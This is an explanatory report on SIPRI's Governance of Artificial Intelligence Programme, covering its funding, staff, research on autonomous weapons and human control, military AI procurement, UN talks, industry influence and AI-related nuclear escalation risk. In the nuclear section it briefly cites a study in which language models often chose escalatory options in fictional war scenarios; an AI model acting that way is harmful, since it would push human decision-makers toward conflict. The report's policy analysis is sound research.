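# Vincent Boulanin and SIPRI's Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme

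## The programme, its director and its agenda

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. It was founded in 1966 and is based in Solna, on the edge of Stockholm. Its Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme, which dates from about 2023, consists of a handful of researchers led by the political scientist Vincent Boulanin. They study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects international peace and security, and what governments, international organisations and AI developers could do about the risks.

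### SIPRI and its income

Most people outside the field know SIPRI for its databases of arms transfers, military spending and arms producers, and for its yearly estimates of nuclear arsenals. It is legally a Swedish foundation. Its statutes, printed in SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2022* (2023), commit it to scientific research on conflict and cooperation, to help people understand the conditions for a stable peace.

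The Swedish Parliament pays SIPRI a core grant of 28.4 million kronor a year. The amount did not change between 2021 and 2025, so inflation has reduced its value. In 2025 it covered about a quarter of SIPRI's operating income of 112.6 million kronor, while outside projects brought in 78.9 million, or 70 per cent, according to SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026). In the 2022 accounts, Swedish government agencies supplied nearly half of the project money and other governments a little under a quarter, with smaller amounts from the EU, the UN and other international organisations, and private foundations. Including the core grant, the Swedish state provided about 60 per cent of SIPRI's income that year, a large share for an institute that calls itself independent. The governing board is more international. In 2025 it had a Swedish chair, the former prime minister Stefan Löfven, and members from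 Ghana, Singapore, Egypt, France, India and the United States, among other countries.

When a small research group relies on project funding, its grants run out and its choice of topics depends partly on what funders will pay for. SIPRI as a whole ran deficits in 2023 and 2024 before returning to a small surplus in 2025. Its published accounts do not split income by programme, so they do not show what the AI work costs or how much of it depends on any single funder.

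### From emerging technologies to an AI programme

SIPRI first took up AI as part of its wider work on new military technology. On its web page *Emerging military and security technologies*, SIPRI describes a research area that also covers 3D printing, space, biotechnology, quantum technology and cyberwarfare, and that aims to identify the risks and benefits of each early enough for governments to act. AI is still formally one initiative within that area, alongside separate initiatives on autonomy in weapon systems and on emerging technologies and the law of war. The programme's staff publish under all three, which is one reason its output is hard to count.

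Boulanin took a doctorate in political science at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales in Paris and joined SIPRI in 2014. That year he published a chapter with Renaud Bellais on high-tech management of the EU's external borders, and a policy brief with Tanya Ogilvie-White on cyber threats and nuclear dangers. SIPRI's staff biography, *Dr Vincent Boulanin*, still lists among his specialities arms production, surveillance technology and securitization theory, the study of how politicians and officials turn an issue into a matter of security. He had studied the defence industry and the politics of security before he turned to AI, and the programme's reports keep that emphasis, concentrating on who builds a technology, who buys it and which institutions could restrain them.

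The link was the autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. In 2016 Boulanin contributed a paper on mapping the development of autonomy in the military sphere to an informal meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. States replaced those informal meetings with a formal group of governmental experts ("the UN expert group" below), which has discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. Boulanin has presented to the group several times and has also briefed the UN Security Council on emerging technologies.

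By 2020 Boulanin was working on a wider range of subjects. His biography in *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists him as lead author of three reports from that year. They covered AI and nuclear risk, responsible research and innovation, and, in a report written with the International Committee of the Red Cross, human control over weapons. He was therefore already working on the programme's main subjects about three years before it began.

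It is less clear when the programme became a separate unit. SIPRI gives no founding date in its annual report for 2022 or its *Annual Review 2023* (2024), and the best evidence is Boulanin's job titles. In mid-February 2023 he chaired a session at a summit in The Hague, and in its news report on the event SIPRI (2023) called him a senior researcher on emerging military and security technologies. In April, when SIPRI announced a joint project with UNODA, it called him programme director but did not name the programme. The name was public by November, when SIPRI (2023) ended an account of a student workshop with a paragraph about the "SIPRI Governance of AI Programme".

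The programme probably began between February and April 2023, and it certainly existed by November. The February limit is uncertain because sources can be slow to update job titles. As late as September 2026, the staff directory of the EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, under *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute*, listed Boulanin as "Programme Director" in the heading but as a senior researcher on emerging technologies in the text below it. Sources can also apply a later title to an earlier event. In its review of 2023, SIPRI captioned a photograph from the February summit with his title as director of the AI programme, but it published that review in 2024 and may have used his title at that time.

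The UNODA project started at about the same time, in April 2023, with a three-year grant that the Council of the European Union had approved in November 2022. The new grant may have prompted SIPRI to set up the programme, though SIPRI has not said so.

### The agenda

SIPRI groups its AI research under three themes. The wording on its *Artificial intelligence* web page is almost the same as it was in November 2023.

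One theme is how armed forces may use AI in conventional, cyber and nuclear systems. It includes autonomous weapons and decision support systems. The latter are software that helps people make military decisions, for example by proposing targets, but does not itself apply force. For nuclear weapons, the theme covers the surrounding systems, such as those for command and control.

Another is risk, which SIPRI divides into humanitarian and strategic. The humanitarian questions are mostly about international humanitarian law, which limits how armed conflict may be fought and, among other things, obliges fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians. One such question is whether a commander can meet that duty when software has picked the target. The strategic questions concern relations between states, such as whether AI could speed up a crisis or make a nuclear-armed government less sure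 of its defences. SIPRI puts possible benefits under the same heading, including help with verifying arms control and export controls.

The last theme is governance, through international law, arms control and responsible research and innovation. Existing law binds states and their armed forces, so much of the work is establishing what it requires. Arms control needs states to agree on something new, and progress is slow. Besides the UN expert group, the main forum is Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of summits for states, industry, researchers and civil society that began with the February 2023 meeting in The Hague. Boulanin's session there, which SIPRI held with the Swiss foreign ministry, was about AI in nuclear forces, and SIPRI ran a parallel session on autonomous weapons and humanitarian law. In 2024 he became an expert for a related body, the Global Commission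 on Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, two of Boulanin's colleagues, point out in the SIPRI essay *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) that states have not yet agreed on what outcome they want for military AI, either at REAIM or in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. States are due to discuss the question in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, in talks that the First Committee mandated on 30 October 2026.

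Responsible innovation makes developers responsible for foreseeing and reducing the harms of their work while they are still doing it. The UN Secretary-General had already recommended it in 2018 as a way for universities, companies and governments to reduce the risks of new technologies, as SIPRI noted in the abstract of its 2020 report on responsible innovation in the military use of AI. The later project with UNODA applied the idea to civilian AI, which people may misuse for disinformation, cyberattacks or terrorism. SIPRI's list covers civilian AI only under this last theme, although it is the subject of Boulanin's largest current partnership with the UN.

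### Staff and partners

In March 2026 SIPRI listed six people under its AI research, five of them in the programme. Besides Boulanin, the programme has two senior researchers, Blanchard and Netta Goussac. Blanchard works on the control of autonomy in weapon systems and on how organisations govern their own use of AI; his background includes political theory and the ethics of war. Goussac has written on humanitarian law, on multilateral policy for autonomous weapons and, with Boulanin, on how armed forces should buy AI. Bruun, a researcher, studies how autonomous weapons and military AI affect compliance with humanitarian law and the way states interpret it. Jules Palayer currently works on regulation and responsible innovation, according to his SIPRI biography, and taught security studies at Leiden University before he came to Stockholm. Lora Saalman, the only one of the six outside the programme,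 is an associate senior fellow attached to two of SIPRI's broader research areas.

There is little sign of change since. Blanchard and Bruun were publishing for SIPRI in late November 2026, and the consortium's September directory lists both of them, along with Boulanin and Palayer. It has no entry for Goussac, but it has none for Saalman either and covers only part of SIPRI's staff, so these omissions are weak evidence that anyone has left. One junior post seems to have gone. Rafael Andersson Lipcsey, a research assistant, had a SIPRI biography in early 2025 but was not on the list a year later.

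SIPRI's early work on AI was largely Boulanin's, but others have written most of it since. SIPRI's list of AI publications from May 2019 to February 2026 has 23 entries, and he is an author or editor of seven, including four of the six from 2019 and 2020 but only three of the seventeen since. The list is incomplete (it omits a 2021 report on autonomous weapons and international law for which UNODA names him as lead author), but the trend is clear enough. Since 2020 his colleagues have written most of the programme's reports on autonomous weapons, and researchers elsewhere in the institute have also contributed a good deal. The largest contribution has come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, which has its own director, Wilfred Wan, and contributed to most of the recent reports on AI and nuclear weapons.

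The EU pays for the work with UNODA, and Boulanin has also led joint projects with the International Committee of the Red Cross and with the IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers. SIPRI is a partner in AutoPractices, a project on military AI hosted by the Centre for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark (SIPRI 2025). Mistra Geopolitics, a Swedish research programme, funded the report *Artificial Intelligence for Climate Security* (Kim and Boulanin 2023). The Talos Fellowship, which places people in AI governance work, sent an intern in the summer of 2024. Her brief, according to SIPRI's *Vivianne Manlai*, included norms for AI agents and the testing of AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These subjects are closer to AI safety research than to SIPRI's traditional work.

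### Working from open sources

SIPRI bases its data and analysis on open sources, which cover some weapons better than others. Frigates and tanks appear in budgets, contracts and photographs. Warheads are harder to track, and even after decades of practice SIPRI labels its nuclear figures as approximate. Software is harder still, because a photograph of a drone does not show whether it can choose its own target, and an update can add or remove that ability overnight. A database of military AI modelled on the arms transfers database would therefore have little data to draw on, and the programme has mostly produced other kinds of evidence.

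The programme's mapping work is closest to the institute's traditional method. Researchers collect what armies, companies and journalists have made public about systems and suppliers, and look for patterns. Boulanin's 2016 paper did this, as does a new SIPRI report on the military AI industry, which Blanchard and Bruun drew on for their November essay. Mapping can establish that a type of system exists or that a company is in the market, but it is a poor guide to how well the systems work, since much of the public information comes from people with something to sell or hide.

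Legal analysis depends much less on secret information, because the treaties are public and a lawyer can reason about what they require of a system from a fair description of what it does. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), which Bruun and Marta Bo wrote for SIPRI, examines, for instance, when a company that supports military AI becomes a lawful target. They can answer much of that from existing law and scholarship. They rely on published accounts for how AI was used in attacks in Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela, and note that few such cases have been reported so far. This method can identify the legal questions that a given strike raises, but it can seldom establish whether the army complied with the law.

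The programme consults people with more direct knowledge when the public record falls short. In February 2025 SIPRI held a workshop on bias in military AI with participants from governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross, OpenAI and the data-analysis company Palantir. In September 2026 the programme brought officials from defence and foreign ministries together with companies, academics and experts from NATO and elsewhere to compare how states and industry deal with each other when they design and buy military AI. SIPRI (2026) described that meeting as a closed dialogue. Officials and engineers can speak more frankly in private, but readers cannot check who said what or who was absent, which fits poorly with a commitment to open sources.

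In its civilian work the programme consults AI developers in much the same way, because they know best what their systems can do and how someone might misuse them. They also have a commercial interest in which rules are adopted. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a state relying on companies for its technical understanding may keep the formal right to decide but lose its independence of judgement. A research institute makes no rules, but it faces a similar difficulty whenever the companies it studies are also its informants.

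## Mapping and legal analysis of military AI

SIPRI's research on military AI began with *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), which tried to establish what autonomy armed forces already had in their weapons. By 2016 diplomats had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons for three years, but most governments felt they did not yet understand the subject well enough to decide whether to regulate it. The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded the year-long study.

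### The 2017 inventory

The two researchers recorded which functions each machine could perform without human input, rather than classifying whole weapons as autonomous or non-autonomous. They grouped these functions under five headings: mobility, targeting, intelligence, working with other systems, and monitoring the machine's own condition. A drone that picks its own targets raises many more legal problems than one that only lands itself, and labelling both "autonomous" would hide that difference.

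They covered systems in use or under development in twelve large arms-producing countries. Their sources included industry guides, company websites, press reports, interviews, scientific articles and YouTube videos. They looked for at least three independent sources per system but often could not find them, and they colour-coded each entry for reliability. By April 2017 the dataset held 381 systems, of which 175 were weapons, 195 were unarmed and 11 were of unclear status.

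Autonomy in movement was the most common kind. At least 154 systems had some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of these, the software helped a human operator, who decided whether to fire. Another 49 could engage a target without direct human involvement. Twenty-four were surveillance systems, all but one of them known to be unarmed. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not tell whether the remaining 31, mostly air defences, could fire by themselves.

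Most of the 49 weapon systems protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, and their crews used the autonomous mode only when an attack came too fast for a person to react. The only offensive type was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it finds a target. People still chose the area, the duration and the category of target beforehand.

The targeting software was crude. It compared sensor readings with stored templates, such as a tank's shape and height or a submarine's sound, and worked poorly in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Robotic sentry guns could detect people but could not tell soldiers from civilians, though one retired Samsung model could recognise raised arms as surrender.

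Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that the UN expert group should stop debating "full" autonomy and instead study how autonomy changes human control. They also wanted the group to look beyond targeting to swarms and software that processes intelligence.

The inventory is good evidence that autonomous engagement already existed and was mostly defensive. It is weaker evidence of how many such systems existed. It excludes guided missiles and torpedoes because mapping them would have required a separate study, so 49 is a minimum for the kinds of systems it covers and reveals little about the world total. For a fifth of the targeting systems, open sources did not establish whether they could engage targets autonomously, and classified systems would not have entered the dataset.

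It is also old, dating from 2017, when machine learning for target recognition was still confined to the laboratory. Blanchard has since written, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, that the war in Ukraine has made autonomous weapons "a battlefield reality".

### Three kinds of human control

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) asked what type and degree of human control the law, ethics and military practice require. SIPRI wrote the report with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) after a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019.

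Boulanin and colleagues start from the premise that an autonomous weapon attacks when something in its surroundings triggers it, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. Humanitarian law, however, places its duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Boulanin and colleagues therefore argue that users must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and must exercise their own judgement over each specific attack.

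They describe three ways to meet it:

- Control over the weapon: limits on the type of target, the area, the length of operation and the force of the effects, with a means of switching it off.
- Control over the environment: using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates.
- Control through human–machine interaction: a person supervises the weapon and can intervene.

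Each makes up for gaps in the others. A weapon that attacks only tanks needs less supervision than one that attacks vehicles in general, since civilians drive vehicles too. But a narrow target profile is not enough by itself, because legal protection can change quickly, for instance when a soldier surrenders, and a sensor that measures heat or shape will not detect the change.

The authors are wary of relying on supervision. They quote a description of the job of watching over a Patriot air defence battery as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". They also cite a staffing formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

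Nh = Nv + Np + 1

Here Nh is the number of people needed, Nv is the number of vehicles, Np is the number of payloads on them, and the last person is a safety officer. One drone with a camera and a missile would need four people. That is a problem for armed forces that hope autonomy will save manpower, one of the motives the 2017 study had found.

The UN expert group had listed the phases in which people can exercise control, from early study and design to purchase, deployment and use. Boulanin and colleagues objected to treating these phases as equally important, because careful design does not excuse a commander from judging each attack.

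This kind of analysis holds up well when technology changes, because none of the three controls depends on a particular machine. Its weak point is the threshold of "reasonable certainty", which has no numerical definition, so two competent lawyers could disagree about whether a given commander had reached it. The report also leaves open whether states should write the limits into new law or settle for standards and best practice, the question that divided them in Geneva.

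### From weapons to targeting software

Boulanin's colleagues took over this line of work. He was the third of three authors on a 2022 report about accountability, according to SIPRI's list of publications. Bruun, Bo and Goussac wrote the 2023 report on what humanitarian law permits, prohibits and requires.

By 2025 the programme was paying more attention to decision support systems. The 50 weapons in the 2017 dataset whose software only advised an operator had attracted less concern than the 49 that could fire on their own. Legal scholars had also paid comparatively little attention to decision support systems, as Dorsey and Bo (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. In June 2025 SIPRI published Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, which follows both technologies through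 the targeting cycle, the series of steps by which an armed force chooses and attacks a target, and compares the human role, the risk of unintended harm and the legal issues.

Only an autonomous weapon applies force itself, but in practice the difference between it and a decision-support system may be small. An officer who has seconds to approve a suggested target, and no independent way to check it, contributes little judgement. The peace organisation PAX and the campaign group Privacy International go further, concluding in Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* that decision support makes meaningful human control impossible. The research on supervision in the 2020 report supports their concern but not the claim that such control is impossible, since it found that training, staffing and interface design all affect how well people supervise machines.

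A related concern is bias, meaning systematic error that falls more heavily on some people or objects than on others. When SIPRI published *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* in August 2025, it observed that governments increasingly raise bias in debates on military AI but rarely discuss it in depth. One source of bias, a shortage of training data, was already visible in 2017. Target recognition software needs examples of each target in many settings and weather conditions, and for human targets in particular such data were scarce and often secret. Software trained on a narrow sample will make more mistakes on whatever the sample left out. If those mistakes fall on civilians of a certain region or appearance, the army using the software has a foreseeable problem complying with the rule of distinction.

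### A legal duty in the purchase of a system

If control at the moment of attack depends on what the software can do, the buyer has to ask about this before buying it. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) note that states are already changing their purchasing rules to get AI faster. They argue that states should use this opportunity to build their legal obligations and political commitments into procurement, and that this will not happen unless someone deliberately designs the process to do so.

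One such obligation is the legal review required by Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, in which member states check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. SIPRI derives a similar check for military AI from the principle of lawfulness, under which a state should find out before buying a system whether it can use it in line with its obligations. Goussac and Boulanin describe procurement as identifying a gap in capability, engaging with industry, inviting and evaluating proposals, and testing and accepting the product. Suppose an army wants software that finds armoured vehicles in drone footage and proposes them as targets. The duty could apply at those stages as follows.

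1. Identifying the gap. The army writes down what it needs and where. "Armoured vehicles in open country" gives its lawyers something they can assess. "Hostile vehicles" does not, because hostility is not visible from the air.
2. Engaging with industry. The army tells companies which legal questions it will ask and what evidence it expects, such as where the training footage came from and in what conditions the software fails.
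3. Evaluating proposals. It rejects bidders who will not open their software to testing, and writes access to test results and notice of updates into the contract.
4. Testing and acceptance. It runs the software on footage with buses, tractors and bad weather. Its lawyers use the error rates to decide whether a commander could lawfully rely on the suggestions, and under what restrictions.

Bruun and Bo point out in their October 2026 analysis for SIPRI that suppliers will need to constantly monitor and update many AI products during use. After the army accepts the software, an update that changes how it recognises vehicles could make the original review worthless, so the army would have to repeat it.

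Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states adapt their procurement along these lines, publish what they expect of suppliers and raise the subject in international talks. Publishing expectations seems the most useful of the three, since a company can design for a requirement only if it knows about it in time.

The approach depends on a buyer who wants to ask the questions and has staff who can judge the answers. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, describes the United States moving away from both conditions. The strategy requires contracts to allow "any lawful use", which shifts responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government, while retirements and job cuts shrink the workforce that would have to manage it. Procurement rules may therefore have the least effect in the United States, which spends more on its armed forces than any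 other country. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether such rules work anywhere, because the evidence is in contracts and legal reviews that governments seldom publish.

### The UN expert group

This research has reached diplomats mainly through the UN expert group. The group's mandate for 2024–26 was to formulate elements of an "instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's SIPRI Yearbook chapter, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026), describes where the group stood at the end of 2025.

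Support was growing for a two-tier structure. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that no one can use in compliance with humanitarian law, and the second would place limits and requirements on all the others. States had not agreed on which weapons belonged in which tier or on how to define autonomous weapons. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Most other states thought "identify" was redundant and feared that it would narrow the group's work.

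The chair's draft contained the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states endorsed. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that existing law already implies such control. The United States regarded it as useful guidance but not a legal requirement. Under the first reading, a state that gives up such control is already breaking the law.

In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Others thought existing law was sufficient, and in a body that works by consensus, a few of them can block negotiations. In December the General Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution urging the group to complete its work. The United States, which had supported the previous year's text, voted against it, as did Russia and Israel. Bruun and colleagues thought it unclear whether the group could agree before its mandate ended. The convention's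 review conference, scheduled for November 2026, was to decide what would follow. States that want a treaty could also move to the General Assembly or negotiate outside the UN, as others did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

### Military AI beyond weapons

Talks on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons began more recently. When the UN Secretary-General asked for views on these uses, 31 states replied by 2025, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. SIPRI researchers then took part in three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which dialogues planned there for 2027 and 2028 will continue. Governments that have not yet formed positions are more open to outside advice, which gives both a small institute and companies a chance to influence them.

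SIPRI has also taken part in all three REAIM summits, most recently in February 2026. The first summit set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. South Korea launched the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, at the UN Security Council in September 2025. GC REAIM (2025) lists Boulanin as a member of the expert advisory group, not as a commissioner. The commissioners included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the engineer Missy Cummings.

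It is hard to say how much of this has changed policy. The expert group's own 2023 report included the two-tier idea a year before Bruun's *Towards a Two-tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) set out possible elements for it, so SIPRI developed the proposal but did not originate it. SIPRI's influence on the use of human control is also uncertain. Boulanin and his co-authors recommended it as the organising concept in 2020 partly because many governments already used it.

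There are clearer signs of access. Canada's defence department held an event with SIPRI at the expert group in March 2026 to present the procurement report, and a Korean translation followed in June with the peace group PEACEMOMO. The campaign Stop Killer Robots includes the 2017 inventory among its resources. In 2026 a conference of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn also discussed procurement as a means of governance, according to the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), though it may have done so independently of SIPRI's work. None of this shows that a government changed its position because of SIPRI's findings.

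### Industry and the case for a treaty

Some advocates of a ban would regard much of this activity as a distraction. Human Rights Watch (2020) argued that a new treaty should make fully autonomous weapons illegal, and that technology would outpace diplomacy unless states soon moved from abstract talk to negotiations. It was criticizing governments, but the criticism could also apply to work on "responsible" military AI, because guidelines and procurement clauses let a government show activity without accepting a prohibition. The Secretary-General's 2025 report records a similar view, that initiatives outside the UN could undermine more inclusive efforts within it.

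Human Rights Watch was right that progress was slow, since the expert group still had no mandate to negotiate at the end of 2025. It is less clear that softer frameworks are to blame. In December 2025 the United States, Russia and Israel also opposed a General Assembly resolution that did little more than convene the June 2026 exchanges on military AI. Governments that reject even a three-day discussion would probably reject a treaty even without the REAIM summits. The objection is stronger for less hostile governments, which can cite voluntary commitments as a reason to wait. Procurement rules would still be necessary after a treaty, because someone has to check that what an army buys complies with it.

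The companies' role is a more difficult matter for SIPRI. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found that civilian technology firms led innovation in autonomy but often had little interest in military contracts. That has changed. In December 2026 Anduril and Palantir entered SIPRI's annual ranking of the world's hundred largest arms producers for the first time, with the fastest growth of any company on the list, according to Al-Monitor's *US AI giants join top arms makers amid record sales* (2026). The ranking is separate from the AI programme's work, but Palantir had taken part in SIPRI's workshop on bias less than two years earlier.

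One reason to talk to such firms is that they make the design choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it, as Khotcholava (2026) notes in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute. SIPRI's closed dialogue in September 2026 was part of a project on how to consider humanitarian law at the design stage. The project is to produce recommendations for states on norms, standards and guidance for industry, so companies had a chance to comment on requirements that may later bind them.

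Two months later the programme published *Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which applies the 2017 approach to companies and their influence on policy. In the accompanying SIPRI essay, Blanchard and Bruun describe regulatory capture as the point at which industry's engagement becomes undue influence over policies, norms and standards. Their test is whether officials deal with companies from "informed authority", which includes setting the terms of companies' participation. They cite the call in the 2026 REAIM outcome document for states to strengthen their links with industry as one sign of demand for more contact.

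The essay shows that the programme is aware of the danger and willing to publish on it, which is to its credit because SIPRI needs the companies' cooperation. But the essay cannot show that SIPRI's own meetings are free of the problem. In its account of the September dialogue, SIPRI named the ICRC, NATO and the UN's disarmament research institute as participants but none of the companies. In their 2020 report, SIPRI and the ICRC thanked 29 workshop participants by name and stated in the preface that the findings did not necessarily reflect the participants' views. If SIPRI named the companies in the same way, readers could see which ones had been heard before the Geneva dialogues begin.

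## Expert workshops on AI and nuclear risk

SIPRI judges AI's effect on nuclear weapons mainly by its effect on strategic stability. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a condition in which states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to enlarge their arsenals. Both incentives depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A government that fears losing its weapons in an attack has a reason to fire early in a crisis and to build more weapons in peacetime.

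SIPRI has relied heavily on expert workshops because governments reveal very little about their nuclear command systems and lawyers cannot learn from any treaty how a frightened leader will behave.

### The 2019–2020 project

SIPRI began this work with regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, and a further one in New York that brought the regions together. The participants were AI experts and people who studied or worked on arms control, nuclear strategy and regional security. The project produced three volumes of essays. Boulanin edited the volume on Euro-Atlantic perspectives (May 2019), Lora Saalman edited the one on East Asia (October 2019), and Petr Topychkanov the one on South Asia (April 2020).

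Boulanin then led the synthesis, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (June 2020), written with Saalman and three other colleagues. It combines the workshop discussions with data the team collected on nuclear-armed states' technology and strategy, including their military modernization plans, and considers both the stabilizing and destabilizing effects of AI. The paper argues, as SIPRI's later papers do, that a state that believes a rival is technologically ahead may doubt that its own weapons would survive an attack, and be more tempted to strike first. AI could therefore do harm even if it works badly, as long as the other side believes it works well.

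The synthesis predates today's large language models. In September 2024, Vladislav Chernavskikh of SIPRI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme wrote in a SIPRI background paper that the subject needed to be re-examined because of recent advances in machine learning. Three more papers followed in 2025.

### Where AI could raise the risk

Early-warning systems use satellites and radar to detect incoming missiles, but their software can report a false attack or miss a real one. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to pass on the alarm. Such errors are most dangerous when a state is prepared to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads land, as the United States and Russia are. Su and colleagues add that states may automate further for fear of missing a real attack. They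 acknowledge that nobody has yet directly linked AI to the early-warning systems behind launch-on-warning postures, although several governments have explored the idea.

In command and control, AI could help leaders interpret a crisis and choose a response. But there have been few nuclear crises, so developers have little data to train such software on, and an adversary might corrupt that data. Users may also accept its output without examining it, a tendency known as automation bias. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which language models often chose escalatory options in fictional scenarios. The study is weak evidence about current systems because the models it tested are now several generations old and the scenarios had no real stakes.

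Delivery systems have attracted less attention. The main example is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. A weapon that travels for long periods out of contact with its operators would be hard to recall.

AI in conventional forces may matter more than any of these, because it is spreading faster and no nuclear pledge covers it. One effect is less time for decisions. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which have AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The missile's speed and the short distance explain that figure better than AI does, but it shows how little time there already is for such decisions.

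The other effect is to put an opponent's arsenal in danger, because better sensors and target recognition could help find mobile launchers and submarines. In 2024 and 2025 Ukraine used AI-guided drones to damage Russian early-warning radar sites and strategic bombers, and Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists drones among the aerospace threats that could justify nuclear use. These attacks are the closest thing to a real test so far, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. In the United States, a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued for mobile land-based missiles because AI and new sensors might expose American submarines. This is only a proposal so far, but it shows how AI could undermine strategic stability by encouraging an arms race.

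Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the larger, more varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, but they expect those of India, Pakistan and North Korea to be more vulnerable.

### An escalation path

Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. Combined with other mechanisms they describe, such an attack could unfold as follows between two nuclear-armed states, A and B.

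1. A and B are fighting a conventional war. A uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a satellite, intending to blind B's conventional forces. B also relies on the satellite for warning of nuclear attack.
2. B cannot tell why it has lost the satellite. Its decision support system combines the outage with other signs, such as drones near B's mobile missile launchers, and predicts that A is about to attack B's nuclear forces.
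3. B's officers cannot see how the software reached this conclusion, and they have minutes to check it. They pass it up as their own assessment.
4. B's leader concludes that B will soon be unable to retaliate, and that a nuclear strike on A's nuclear forces is the best option left.

Strategists call this inadvertent escalation because A crossed a threshold without realizing it. Step 2 is technically the weakest step. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because that follows from physics, but it is much less reliable at inferring what an enemy intends.

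Several things could stop the sequence. China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which slows any launch. In France, Russia and the United States, the leader alone can decide to launch, whereas China may require a collective decision. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest requiring several layers of human authorization and training operators to check a system's output against other sources.

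They ask whether AI creates new risks, worsens old ones or changes the nature of escalation altogether, and leave the question open. This example best fits the second answer. Well before machine learning, armed forces used the same satellites for nuclear and conventional missions and trusted machines too much. AI worsens these risks by making the attack more tempting and the warning harder to question.

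### The two programmes and their workshops

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme now leads much of this work, and SIPRI lists the 2025 papers under its research on those weapons as well as under AI. Fei Su, of SIPRI's China and Asia Security Programme, was the lead author of both of that year's papers on governance. She wrote them with Wilfred Wan, who directs the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, and Chernavskikh, who also works there. Boulanin and Palayer commented on drafts of the October report, but nobody from the AI programme co-wrote either paper. Chernavskikh wrote the escalation paper with Palayer, who is from the AI programme. It deals with decision support and autonomy in conventional forces, which are the AI programme's speciality.

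Researchers from both programmes also led the sessions at two workshops in 2025. SIPRI reported that the June workshop, funded by the German foreign ministry, covered how states are building AI into nuclear and conventional systems, what human involvement means, and possible red lines. At the September workshop, diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, spent two days in Stockholm working through three scenarios. According to SIPRI, the aim was to establish whether military AI creates new escalation risks or worsens existing ones, and then to develop measures to reduce them.

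Such meetings are a good way to find mechanisms that one specialist would miss, since an engineer may know how a classifier fails and a former official how an alert travels up the chain of command. They are less useful for estimating how likely those mechanisms are to occur. No war between nuclear-armed states has ended in a nuclear exchange, so the experts' judgement cannot be checked against outcomes, and the few near misses all involved older technology. Participants with access to secret systems cannot discuss them freely, and the others are partly guessing. The organizers' choice of scenario also affects the findings, since a discussion that starts from an escalating crisis will naturally produce ways for it to escalate.

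Agreement between SIPRI's papers is also weak confirmation, because they are not independent. SIPRI's 2025 work cites the 2020 synthesis repeatedly, and several contributors had worked on that synthesis or cite one another. It would be stronger evidence if officials from rival states, asked separately, identified the same dangers.

### Could AI make nuclear forces safer?

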